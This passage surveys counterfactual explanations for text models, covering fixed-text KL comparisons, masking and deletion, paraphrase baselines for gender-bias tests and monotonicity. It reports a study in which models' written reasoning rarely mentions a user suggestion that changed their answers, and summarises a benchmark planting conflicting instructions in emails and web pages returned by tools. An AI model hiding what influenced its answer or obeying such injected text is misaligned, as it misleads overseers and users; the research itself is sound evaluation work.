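Holding the text fixed avoids the choice of noise altogether, because nothing is sampled after the original text. The model reads that text after each of the two prompts and reports, at every position, the probabilities it would have given to the next token. A common measure of how much they differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KLₜ = Σᵥ p′ₜ(v) · ln(p′ₜ(v)/pₜ(v))

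Here pₜ(v) and p′ₜ(v) are the probabilities of token v at position t under the original and the changed prompt. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. For the colours, it is 0.3 · ln 0.5 + 0.6 · ln 2 + 0.1 · ln 1, or about 0.21.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Im and colleagues gave two small models people's accounts of real conflicts and asked whether the author of each account was in the wrong. The changed prompt added one sentence in which the user suggested that the author was. For each account, the models wrote one response to each prompt, and the researchers scored both responses under both prompts.

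| | Gemma-4-E4B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without the suggestion | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Correct answers with the suggestion | 72.6% | 62.5% |
| Responses found to mention the suggestion, out of 500 | 4 | 113 |

The suggestion made both models less accurate, but Gemma almost never mentioned it. The counts may be too low, since they come from a keyword search followed by a manual check. Even so, someone who read only the responses would usually see no sign that the suggestion had affected them.

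The fixed-text comparison detects effects too small to notice in sampled texts. In one account, the author had complained about a delayed flight in front of the flight attendants. When Im and colleagues simulated part of the effect of removing the suggestion, Gemma became more likely to write that the author was responding to the attendants' poor "behavior" or "handling" instead of poor "service".

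To find where in the model such effects arise, Im and colleagues trained a small network to adjust the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, about halfway through its layers. They wanted the model to produce the probabilities it would give for one prompt while reading the other. For DeepSeek, this removed 47.8% of the KL divergence. Training the network to copy the other prompt's activations instead, which is more common, removed only 20.4%, and for Gemma it made the match worse.

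The most important adjustments were often at the question and at line breaks, indents and punctuation marks. Im and colleagues then tested these positions in the original model by replacing their activations with those from the other prompt. This removed 16.2% of the divergence for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, several times as much as replacing the same number of activations at random. This is good evidence that these positions carry some of the suggestion's influence, but more than four fifths of the divergence remains unexplained. The study also covers only one suggestion and one kind of question.

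Holding the text fixed has a more general limit. Suppose a suggestion makes a model more likely to begin with "Yes", and the rest of the response just defends that answer. Once "Yes" is in the text, both prompts may give nearly the same probabilities for everything that follows. The comparison then shows a difference at only one token, even though the suggestion could have changed the whole response. It shows where a prompt has a direct effect, but not what the model would have written under the other prompt.

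### The access each method needs

| Method | Question it answers | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh runs of both prompts | How does the change affect what the model tends to write? | Outputs |
| Reusing recorded noise | What would this text have been with the same luck? | Control of the sampler, including during the original run |
| Inferring the noise | What could this text have been with luck that fits it? | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary and control of the sampler |
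| Abstract counterfactuals | What would the agent have done with the same luck applied to the meaning of its action? | Many outputs and a way to label meanings |
| Scoring a fixed text | At which tokens does the change directly affect the probabilities? | Token probabilities for a text that the user supplies |
| Replacing activations | Which positions inside the model carry the effect? | The model's internal activations |

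Only fresh runs and abstract counterfactuals work with a black-box model that returns nothing but text. A provider could also make recorded noise available by sampling with Gumbel noise and saving the random number generator's state with each answer. Chatzi and colleagues' method needs only a few stored integers per token, so this would take little storage.

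## The assumption that words are on-off features

Every comparison between two prompts starts with someone editing the first to make the second. This step needed little thought for the classifiers that Martens and Provost explained, because a bag of words doesn't record order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are the same input. Removing "bit" leaves no gap, so the classifier receives exactly what it would have received if the author had never used the word.

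A language model receives a sequence of words, in which each word's effect depends on its neighbours. *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2024) describes a program that turned a positive film review negative by changing "never dull" to "never entertaining". "Entertaining" is more favourable than "dull" on its own, so a count of good and bad words would have rated the changed review as more positive.

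### Four ways to take a word away

There is more than one way to remove a word from a sequence. One headline that Goethals and colleagues gave their models was "Columbia University Will Not Divest From Israel, President Says". The table shows four things someone could do to "Not".

| Intervention | Middle of the headline | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Will Divest | The news is now the opposite |
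| Mask | Will ___ Divest | The reader has to guess between "Not", "Soon" and other words |
| Paraphrase | Won't Divest | The news is the same |
| Replace | Will Partly Divest | The news is different, and the headline has a new word |

A bag-of-words classifier treats the first two rows the same unless the mask has its own entry in the vocabulary. For a language model, each row tests something different. Deletion shows what the model writes about a different event, masking shows what it writes when part of the event is hidden, and a paraphrase shows whether the exact wording matters.

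Goethals and colleagues mostly used masking, because the underscores indicate that something is there. All ten of Llama's articles for the Columbia headline leaned right. Masking "Says" left one right-leaning article and masking "Will" left five, but "Not" was not among the explanations. Since PCE-1 tries every word by itself before it stops, masking "Not" must have left at least six. Deleting "Not" might have had a much larger effect, because Llama would then have written about a university that was divesting.

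The dog-story example deleted a word instead of hiding it. That prompt is still grammatical without "horrible", whereas most words in a headline are harder to leave out. An explanation should therefore specify the intervention, such as hiding or deleting a word. For the Columbia headline, the accurate wording is "if 'Says' had been hidden", because "without 'Says'" goes beyond what the test showed.

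### Words, sentences and documents

Someone also has to choose which unit of text to remove. Removing single words gives the most specific explanations, but it can split words that belong together. When OLMo continued the headline "Netanyahu government votes to close Al Jazeera channel in Israel", 7 of 10 articles leaned right, and masking "Al" reduced the number to 1. Few other names fit "___ Jazeera", so the mask hid almost no information. A search that treated the name as one unit would not have produced this explanation.

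Larger units also make the search cheaper. A prompt of ten sentences with 20 words each has 19,900 pairs of words but only 45 pairs of sentences. The drawback is that a sentence can contain one influential phrase and a lot of harmless detail. Goethals and colleagues suggest finding the influential sentences first and then searching for words only within them. Gilo and Markovitch do something similar for long texts, and choose the sentences by calculating

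θ(s) = σ(t without s) − σ(t)

Here t is the text, s is one of its sentences, and σ is the probability the classifier assigns to the desired class. A sentence with a high θ lowers that probability.

Removing larger units tends to disrupt the remaining text less. Removing a word usually breaks the grammar, while removing a sentence leaves the others intact, although a later "he" may no longer refer to anyone. If a company's chatbot receives three policy documents with each question, removing one still leaves an ordinary prompt. For questions about bias, Goethals and colleagues suggest using only pronouns and sensitive attributes as units.

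### What the underscores do

If explanations depended on what the hidden words mean, words such as "of" and "the" should rarely appear in them. Goethals and colleagues' toxicity results allow a rough test. They list explanations for 22 prompt-model pairs, whose prompts contain 286 words in total (counting a prompt twice if both models had explanations for it). Of these words, 58 are "a", "the", "of", "to", "in", "for", "on" or "and".

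Masking one of these eight words was enough for an explanation in 16 of 58 cases (28%), compared with 82 of 228 cases (36%) for other words. This difference could easily be due to chance. Both true rates are probably higher, because the search stops at five explanations.

Some individual results are also hard to explain by the meaning of the masked text. For the prompt "This is the Tinker Bell school of foreign policy that", masking "of" reduced Llama's toxic texts from 6 in 100 to 0, although hardly any other word fits the gap. In another prompt, masking a stray quotation mark reduced OLMo's toxic texts from 12 in 100 to 3.

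These results suggest that the gap itself affects the model's output, whichever word it covers, but Goethals and colleagues did not make the comparison that would confirm this. The gap may have this effect because text with underscores often comes from worksheets and forms, so a model that continues it in the same style would write less toxic text. Chance may explain some of the smaller falls, but not OLMo's fall from 24 to 0 when "for" was hidden in the sentence about the suspended teacher. The meaning of small words can also matter, since being suspended "for" doing something is different from being suspended "after" doing it.

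A simple control would keep every word of the prompt, insert the same underscores between two of them, and generate a new batch of texts. If toxic texts become just as rare as when a word is hidden, the gap is responsible. The control should cover each position in the prompt, because a gap just before the model starts writing may matter more than an earlier one. A word would then count as an explanation only if hiding it lowers the prompt score more than inserting a gap beside it. Goethals and colleagues report that a system's own mask tokens gave results comparable to those with underscores, but mask tokens also leave a gap, so this result doesn't separate the gap's effect from that of hiding the word.

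### Every edit changes several things

Editing without gaps solves only part of the problem. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that any change to a prompt makes incidental changes along with the intended one. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a patient's gender affects a model's diagnosis. The researcher can change "male" to "female", swap the pronouns, or write "gender: female" at the top. Each edit changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the wording in a different way, which may itself affect the diagnosis.

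Epidemiologists call this a compound treatment. "The effect of gender" has a single value only if every way of wording the change has the same effect, an assumption known as treatment variation irrelevance. Yang and colleagues take three possible remedies from epidemiology. The first is to specify the change so precisely that the remaining versions are equivalent. The second is to try many wordings and check that they agree. The third is to accept that the versions differ and look for a meaningful average effect. Yang and colleagues use a version of the third, comparing the targeted edit with a baseline edit, a change of wording that should not matter.

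The main baseline is a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens as the targeted edit. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes the paraphrase, and a program measures the share changed and prompts the model again if it is off by more than half a percentage point. After 50 failures, the program keeps the closest attempt that does not change too much. In one 58-token message from a patient, swapping the gender changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase changed "a somewhat intense ache" to "a fairly intense ache".

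The paraphrase and the edit have to change similar amounts of text, because heavier paraphrases have larger effects. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage their symptoms at home. Its answer changed in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% of cases when it altered 60%. A heavy paraphrase would make almost any small edit look harmless by comparison.

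### Measuring the difference

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of prompts for which the model's answer changes. It ignores changes in probability that leave the answer the same. Yang and colleagues therefore also use the KL divergence and a symmetric version of it, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

P and Q are the model's probabilities for the possible answers before and after the edit. With logarithms to base 2, the JSD lies between 0 (identical distributions) and 1 (no overlap). If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer stays "yes" and the JSD is 0.021. If it falls from 51% to 49%, the most likely answer flips, but the JSD is only 0.0003.

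Each prompt pᵢ has a targeted version pᵢ′ and a baseline version pᵢ″. With d standing for either divergence, the test uses the difference

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the average of Δᵢ is further above zero than chance would explain. Pairing matters because some prompts are sensitive to any edit. Suppose the targeted edit gives divergences of 0.30, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11 on four prompts, and the paraphrase gives 0.27, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.09. The average difference of 0.02 is almost five standard errors in a paired comparison, but only about a quarter of one if the two lists are treated as unrelated.

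A flip rate is one number for the whole dataset, so it gives no list of differences to test. Yang and colleagues redraw the prompts at random 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and count how often the targeted edit does not show the larger effect. They do the same for two other dataset-wide measures, mutual information and the phi coefficient, which show how well the old answers predict the new ones. In simulations, these three measures missed many effects that the two divergences detected. They work especially badly when a model nearly always gives the same answer.

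### Swapping the gender of a patient

Yang and colleagues first applied the comparison to 919 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Each of the 919 describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis that should not depend on gender. They made two versions of each question, one with all the gendered words swapped and one with a randomly chosen sentence paraphrased.

| Model | Answers changed by the swap | Answers changed by the paraphrase | p-value for answers | Average JSD (swap, paraphrase) | p-value for JSD |
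|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 | 0.101, 0.096 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 | 0.041, 0.032 | 0.02 |

Compared with the paraphrase, the 14.9% figure is only weak evidence that the smaller model treats men and women differently, though it looks strong on its own. But the comparison doesn't show that gender has no effect. Judging by the p-value, the 0.8-percentage-point difference has a standard error of about 1.3, so a true difference of 3 points would still be consistent with the data.

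The larger model changed its answers less often, but its reaction to the swap was more distinct from its reaction to the paraphrase. The evidence for this is modest, because a Bonferroni correction for the four tests in the table would require a p-value of about 0.01, and neither result for the larger model is that low.

The paraphrase baseline helps explain why the diagnoses change, but they still change. If swapping the gender in one patient's description changes the diagnosis, the counterfactual is valid for that patient, regardless of whether a paraphrase would also have changed it. A hospital would have good reason to worry about a model that changes one diagnosis in seven when someone rewords a sentence, but the remedy would be a more consistent model rather than a correction for gender bias.

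Yang and colleagues next reanalysed MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influence language models' medical advice more than doctors' advice. It has 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions about managing at home, visiting a clinic, and ordering tests or referrals. The four edits were swapping gendered words, removing them, adding expressions of uncertainty, and adding colourful language. Combining the three questions, four edits, two Llama models and five measures gave 120 tests.

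Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant after correction, and all 5 concerned the effect of colourful language on the 8B model. Colourful language changed the model's answer about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. Gender had no significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing in any test.

Comparing the edits with reruns of the original prompt, which control for a model's randomness, would have led to a different conclusion. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edited prompt's answers differed from the original's by more than reruns did. In 12 of those 14, the edit did not have a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase. Some of the drop from 14 cases to 2 may be because the two tests use different statistics and the paraphrase test is more demanding. Still, reruns control only for the randomness of sampling, and a model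 can react consistently to a change of wording that has nothing to do with gender.

Yang and colleagues also checked that their test could find an effect when there was one. They swapped the gendered words again but asked the models whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% of cases for the 8B model and 96% for the 70B model, far above the paraphrase baseline. Adding a year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the answer, as expected.

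### A bias that survives the comparison

The divergences measure the size of a change but not its direction. For a directional question, Yang and colleagues turned to Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They had two Qwen3 models read 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and choose between the two professions. They then measured the log-odds of "professor", the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "nurse", and fitted

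Δᵢ = β · dᵢ + εᵢ

In this formula, Δᵢ is the log-odds after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the baseline edit, dᵢ is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male, and εᵢ is the part of Δᵢ that the swap does not explain. The coefficient β was about −0.5 for both models, with very small p-values, so making a person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit.

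Despite this clear bias, the swap changed the models' answers less than 1 percentage point more often than the paraphrase did. Lowering the log-odds by half a unit would reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. But the models were nearly always certain, and at a log-odds of 10, the same shift only reduces the probability from 99.995% to 99.993%. The bias could matter more for ambiguous biographies, or in a system that ranks people by the score.

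The same distinction weakens another of Yang and colleagues' results. DiscrimEval is a set of scenarios in which a model makes yes-or-no decisions about people. Changing the description of a 60-year-old man from white to Black raised the 70B Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. Yang and colleagues tested 14 such changes of race, gender or age on 70 scenarios, but none had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase of the same length.

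That comparison ignores the direction of each shift. Suppose every scenario starts at even odds. Changing the race raises the log-odds by 1 in every scenario, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half. Both edits have the same divergence in every scenario, so the test finds no difference, even though the race change always raises the log-odds and the paraphrase has no effect on average. The DiscrimEval results therefore do not rule out a consistent preference. Comparing the average signed shifts would be a better test of discrimination.

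### Whether a paraphrase is a fair control

A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning, but even the one-token example above may not. A doctor could well take "a fairly intense ache" to be worse than "a somewhat intense ache". Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a patient's description is guaranteed to preserve its meaning. If some paraphrases change it, the baseline is too high and real effects of gender can go unnoticed. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a null result as a failure to distinguish two effects, not as proof that the targeted effect is absent.

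Two edits can change the same number of tokens but differ in importance, as when one adds "not" and the other replaces "somewhat". In the MedQA test, the gender swap changed words throughout the description, while the paraphrase changed words in only one sentence. Language models also tend to paraphrase in particular ways, such as with the cheerful tone that Goethals and colleagues suspected in their sentiment study, so the baseline paraphrase may itself bias the output.

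It is hard to find a paraphrase that changes as much text as a large targeted edit. The edits for uncertainty and colourful language usually changed more than half as many tokens as the original contained, and some made the text several times as long. Of the 196 edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 had a paraphrase within the tolerance. The paraphrases for the other 153 changed too little. This gave the targeted edits an advantage, which makes the null results more convincing and the one positive result, for colourful language, a little less convincing. For gender, 98% of the paraphrases were within the tolerance.

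The alternative baseline put a fixed sentence in front of the description: "A family member came with me to the appointment." Against this baseline, both kinds of style edit seemed to have large effects, probably because they changed far more tokens. The sentence may also be relevant, since a patient with a relative to help may find it easier to manage at home. Using several kinds of baseline would show how much a conclusion depends on which one is chosen.

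The two divergences need the model's probabilities for a short list of answers. A black-box model may not provide these probabilities, and they mean little when the output is a long text. Prompt scores can replace the divergences. One can compare how much the score falls after a targeted edit with how much it falls after a baseline edit of the same length elsewhere in the prompt, generating a new batch of texts for each version of the prompt.

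### Edits that read naturally

Researchers sought fluent edits to texts before they applied counterfactual explanations to prompts. At first, people wrote these edits by hand. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which writing and checking one edited text took four to five minutes and cost about 80 cents. Automated methods usually find the influential words, remove them, and have a language model fill the gaps. MiCE chooses the words using the gradient of the classifier's output. Polyjuice, from 2021, rewrites a sentence according to a code that specifies the kind of change. Neither method guarantees a valid counterfactual.

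Gilo and Markovitch's program does, as long as its training data include a text from the desired class. It takes the nearest such text as a first answer and then looks for something closer to the original. At each step it can delete a word, fill a gap with a suggestion from a language model trained on the desired class, or substitute a word that is typical of that class. A second language model filters out candidates that it rates as much less likely than the original text. The program continues from the candidate with the lowest value of

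f = (1 − w) · g + w · h, where h = max(0, (τ − σ)/τ)

Here g is the distance from the original text, σ is the classifier's probability for the desired class, and τ is the required probability. In the first round w is 1, so the program searches for any text that changes the class. It halves w in each later round, which gives more weight to staying close to the original.

For a text generator, this search would take a lot of computation, because each candidate prompt would need its own batch of generated texts. The explanations would also be hard to interpret. Another of Gilo and Markovitch's examples changes "best punjabi food" to "worst punjabi food". The edited phrase is fluent, but the edit both removes "best" and adds "worst", so the result does not show which change mattered.

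Some changes have no natural wording, such as making a pregnant patient male. Yang and colleagues excluded such cases. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) avoid the wording problem by editing the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. They keep the part that has no simple relationship to the attribute being changed and estimate the rest from texts where the attribute has the new value. This requires access to the model's internals and doesn't produce a text to read or send as a prompt.

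### Rewriting twice

A language model can also rewrite a whole text to change one attribute, but it tends to change other things too. *RATE* (2024) deals with this problem for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. It rewrites each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and compares the two rewrites.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for a cheerful tone and 1 point for correct spelling. A cheerful answer with spelling mistakes scores 6.0. The rewriter makes the tone neutral but also corrects the spelling, so the new version scores 6.5, and cheerfulness seems to lower the score by 0.5. When the rewriter makes the answer cheerful again, the score rises to 7.0. Both rewritten versions have correct spelling, so the difference between their scores is the true effect of cheerfulness, 0.5.

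The same procedure could work for prompts. A rewriter would change a patient's gender and then change it back, and researchers would compare the model's answers to the two rewritten descriptions. Unlike a paraphrase baseline, which estimates how much rewording matters in general, this would cancel the side effects of rewriting in each description, but only those that both versions share. If the rewriter adds words whenever it makes a text cheerful and cuts them whenever it makes one neutral, the measured effect of tone will include the effect of length.

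## The assumption of monotonicity

A counterfactual explanation gives the result of one particular change. Someone who makes a larger or smaller change in the same direction can rely on it only if the model is monotone. For numerical features, write x ≤ z when every feature of z is at least as favourable as the same feature of x. A model with score f is monotone if

x ≤ z implies f(x) ≤ f(z)

If a lender's scoring model is monotone, an applicant who improves by more than the lender asked, without letting anything else get worse, still gets the loan. The lender may refuse an applicant who improves by less, but that applicant's score will not fall.

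For text, the corresponding property concerns sets of masked elements. Masking is monotone if hiding more of a prompt S never raises its prompt score p:

E ⊆ F implies p(S with F masked) ≤ p(S with E masked)

Here E ⊆ F means that F contains everything in E. Under monotonicity, if hiding E moves the score across the threshold, hiding any set that contains E does too.

### Overshooting and falling short

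Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that is not monotone, because it favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more. Suppose a lender gives 2 points for each $10,000 of income, 5 points for two to four years in the job and none for any other length of time, and requires 15 points. An applicant with $50,000 and 1 year scores 10, and the explanation is that one more year would have secured the loan. If she waits four years instead of one to be safe, she will score 10 again and the lender will refuse her.

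Making only some of the changes in a counterfactual can also leave an applicant worse off. Barocas and colleagues describe a model in which more debt lowers an applicant's score until their income rises, after which it raises the score. A counterfactual for such a model might combine a raise with more borrowing. An applicant who borrows but doesn't get the raise ends up with a lower score.

The "principal reasons" in American credit notices are even harder to use, because a lender may write "length of employment" without saying whether it was too long or too short. Lenders can avoid these problems by training the model to be monotone, or they can state a range ("two to four years") instead of a single value.

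### Advice that changes along the way

People who fall short may apply again and receive a new explanation. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhou, 2023) studies what happens when they do this repeatedly. In each round, a person moves each numerical feature a fixed fraction of the way to the recommended value and makes each recommended change of category with probability equal to that fraction.

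Zhou proved that the advice stays the same throughout if the search always returns the nearest valid counterfactual. In the original loan example, the applicant with 13 points needed $10,000 more income. After half of that raise, the applicant scores 14. The remaining $5,000 is a distance of 0.25 away and a one-year wait is 0.5 away, so the lender still recommends the raise. Zhou's result doesn't require a monotone model. It also holds for searches that pick the nearest case from a fixed list, such as past applicants who got a loan.

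Most searches are approximate, so following their advice can lead people back to where they started. In one of Zhou's examples, a lender approves people with $10,000 in savings and $1,000 of debt, or with $40,000 in savings and $4,000 of debt. An applicant has $20,000 in savings and $2,000 of debt. The search follows the slope of the model's score to the second combination, and the applicant moves halfway there, to $30,000 and $3,000. From that point the slope leads to the first combination, and moving halfway there returns the applicant to $20,000 and $2,000.

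A monotone score would prevent this loop. The search would never recommend lower savings or more debt, so no round could undo an earlier one. The applicant could also qualify more easily by using savings to pay off $1,000 of debt. That would leave $19,000 in savings and $1,000 of debt, which is at least as good as a combination that the lender approves. Following the advice over several rounds could still take more effort than following the first advice in full, if the search recommended more savings in one round and less debt in the next.

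Searches with a random element can also return a different counterfactual from one round to the next. Zhou simulated a person who starts midway between two counterfactuals and, in each round, moves half the distance to the one the search returns. The search is more likely to return the nearer one. In 42% of cases, at least one round undid earlier progress. With five counterfactuals around the starting point, the total effort was ten times that of going all the way to the first one returned.

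The effects were smaller with real data. Zhou trained random forests on US census and German credit records, and tested three search methods with four ways of choosing a counterfactual. People who completed at least 30% of the recommended change per round nearly always got a favourable prediction within 30 rounds. On the census data, completing 30% or 50% per round raised the total effort by up to 80% in some set-ups. On the German data, the total effort fell for two of the search methods as people completed less of the change per round. According to Zhou, this happens because many counterfactuals lie well beyond the decision boundary, so someone who moves in small steps can stop soon after crossing it.

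Small steps also tended to increase the number of rounds more for women, non-white people and single people than for the comparison groups. The total cost followed no consistent pattern. Zhou did not compare monotone models with non-monotone ones, so the experiments don't show how much of the extra cost monotonicity would have avoided.

### What monotonicity saves in a search

Monotonicity also makes counterfactuals easier to find. In *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) looked for counterfactuals for a black-box model that change the fewest input features. The obvious method tries changing each feature alone, then every pair, and so on. With 1,000 yes-or-no features, there are 1,000 single changes and 499,500 pairs.

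Blanc and colleagues' algorithm instead treats the model as a decision tree, a flow chart that tests one feature at a time until the output is certain. Each input follows one path. Changing a feature that the path never tests leaves the output the same, so any counterfactual with a single change must change a feature on the path. To find counterfactuals with two changes, the algorithm changes each of these features in turn, follows the new path and considers changing the features on it.

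The whole tree would usually be far too large to build, so the algorithm works out only the paths it needs. Monotonicity helps in two ways:

- It shows cheaply where a path ends. The output is certain if the model gives the same answer with all the untested features at their worst values and with all of them at their best, which takes two queries. Without monotonicity, 20 untested yes-or-no features have over a million combinations, and any one of them might give a different answer.
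- It keeps the paths short. Their length depends on the model's sensitivity S, which is the largest number of features that could each change the output by themselves at any one input. S is often much smaller than the total number of features.

If the nearest counterfactual changes Δ of the d features, the number of queries is at most

S^O(Δ) · log d

O(Δ) means at most a constant times Δ, so the formula describes how the number of queries grows, not its exact value. The obvious method needs d^O(Δ) queries. Going from 1,000 features to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of feature pairs but increases log d by only a tenth.

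Blanc and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better on every monotone model. In the worst case, any algorithm needs at least S^Ω(Δ) + Ω(log d) queries, where Ω marks a minimum rate of growth.

A second lower bound applies to local searches, in which every query after the first differs from an earlier one by a single feature. Suppose 1,000 features are all switched off, and the output depends on only one of them, but nobody knows which. A local search may have to try nearly all of them, whereas a search that can switch on 500 at once, see whether the output changes, and keep halving the candidates needs only 10 queries.

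PCE-1, Goethals and colleagues' algorithm for prompts, is a local search in this sense. If one word in a 200-word prompt were responsible for toxic text, PCE-1 would test all 200 words, while repeated halving would need 8 batches of texts. But halving works only if masking is monotone. Otherwise, masking the half that contains the responsible word may also remove a word whose removal cancels the effect.

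### Words that cancel each other

Removal may not be monotone even for a classifier that only adds up points. Suppose the earlier web-page classifier (3 points for "adult", 2 each for "enter" and "welcome", blocked at 5) also deducts 2 points for "recipe". A page with all four words scores 5. Deleting "enter" lowers the score to 3 and unblocks the page, but deleting "recipe" as well raises it to 5 and blocks the page again.

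The remedy for this classifier is to delete only words with positive points, since each deletion then lowers the score regardless of the other words in the text. A language model has no fixed list of such words, because a word's effect can reverse depending on its context.

A classifier might label a sentence negative only if it contains criticism. "The film was not terrible" is not negative, but deleting "not" makes it negative. Deleting "terrible" as well leaves "The film was", which contains no criticism, so the label changes back. The set {not} is therefore a valid explanation, even though deleting the larger set {not, terrible} doesn't change the label.

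For the same reason, someone with a list of offending words can't assume that changing several of them will work as well as changing one. Suppose a model writes gloomy stories from the prompt "The bank did not approve her loan". Deleting "not" turns this into good news, and so does changing "approve" to "reject". Making both edits gives "The bank did reject her loan", and the stories are likely to be gloomy again.

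PCE-1 doesn't test for edits that cancel each other, because it leaves out of its combinations any word that works by itself. For the headline about RFK Jr. and Trump, masking any one of five words was enough to change the result for OLMo, but the search never masked two of them together. Anyone who removes several offending words from a prompt therefore needs to test the final version. When Goethals and colleagues replaced 20 words across 100 headlines, the share of right-leaning articles fell, so the edits can't have cancelled each other in most cases.

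### The cost of checking irreducibility

If removal is monotone, someone can check that a set is irreducible by putting each element back by itself and seeing whether the change in output disappears. This is enough because if removing a set doesn't change the output, removing any subset of it doesn't either. Without monotonicity, every smaller nonempty subset needs its own check, which makes 2ᵏ − 2 checks for a set of k elements.

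| Elements in the set | Checks if removal is monotone (k) | Checks if it is not (2ᵏ − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,022 |

With batches of 10 texts, checking a set of five elements takes 50 texts in the monotone case and 300 otherwise.

Testing more sets also raises the risk that an ineffective one passes by chance. If each ineffective set has a 4.7% chance of passing, as in the earlier example, the probability that at least one passes is 21% for 5 sets and 76% for 30. PCE-1 would then record the smaller, ineffective set and discard the real explanation.

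Apart from such errors, PCE-1's order of search guarantees that its explanations are irreducible even without monotonicity, because the search reaches a set only after every smaller part of that set has failed. The time limit doesn't affect this guarantee, because stopping early only shortens the list of explanations.

Because of the time limit, the list may be incomplete. Before PCE-1 tests its first set of five words from a 12-word headline, it has to test up to 793 smaller sets, which would take 7,930 texts. The short explanations that Goethals and colleagues found are therefore little evidence that long ones are rare.

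The order within each size also matters. Starting with the elements that lowered the score most when hidden alone works well if their effects are roughly additive. But if two words each raise the score when hidden alone and lower it when hidden together, the pair comes near the end of the list.

If masking were monotone, masking the whole prompt would show with one batch whether any explanation exists, since no smaller set could succeed if the largest one failed. If it succeeded, the search could restore the elements one at a time, masking an element again only if restoring it reversed the change. The elements still masked at the end would form an irreducible set, and a 12-word headline would need only 13 batches. Without monotonicity, the set found this way might contain a smaller one that also changes the output.

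### Adding and strengthening instructions

The examples of negation show that language models can respond non-monotonically, but not how often they do. Direct measurements are scarce. The closest is *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), which tested 32 model configurations. In one part, a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) contained a rule, and the user asked the model to break it. The researchers wrote the rule at three levels of strictness for the same 99 test cases.

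| Model | Plain rule | Rule with an order to ignore attempts to override it | The same with a scripted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 32 configurations | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.8% | 96.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |

The average rises and then falls, but the scoring changed along with the prompt. At the strictest level, a model had to obey the rule and also give the prescribed refusal. DeepSeek may have obeyed the rule just as often but refused in its own words. McCauley and colleagues point out that the fall does not establish that violations of the original rule increased. Scoring the same responses on that rule alone would show whether they did.

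The other part of the benchmark hid the conflicting instruction in material the model received from a tool, such as an email or a web page. The definition of success stayed the same at every warning level. Average compliance rose as the warnings became stronger, from 63.4% to 69.3% and then 76.2%.

A stronger prompt can also fail to help. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models that repeat a tool request after it fails. Adding an instruction not to repeat failed requests had no measurable effect, multiplying the probability of a repeat by about 1.07 (interval 0.93 to 1.23). Replacing the text of the failed request with a description of the failure divided the probability by more than 500,000.

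Longer instructions can reduce compliance even when they ask for the same thing. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested nine models on instructions that required an exact count. A longer affirmative wording lowered compliance by 6.7 percentage points, and moving the target later in the instruction lowered it by 18.2. Since the instructions were meant to be equivalent, these drops reflect sensitivity to paraphrase rather than a response to a stronger demand.

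There is better evidence that adding different instructions weakens the ones already there. Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), whose results *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises, gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules about keywords to include. The strongest models' compliance held steady at first and then fell more sharply. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that conflict between instructions is an important reason for such declines, even with ten or fewer instructions.

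Repetition, by contrast, seems to help. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), repeating the whole prompt once improved the accuracy of all seven models tested without reasoning. Three copies usually did about as well as two, and sometimes did better. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the improvement came from the repeated content.

The clearest case of performance rising and then falling as a prompt grows involves worked examples, not instructions. In *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect* (2025), a Mistral model got better at classifying rows of a table as the prompt included more examples, up to 16, then gradually got worse. In *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), too many examples also made some of the models tested worse at classifying software requirements. If a prompt has more examples than the model can use well, removing a few could improve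 the output, even though removing all of them would make it worse.

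## The assumption that inputs can be acted on

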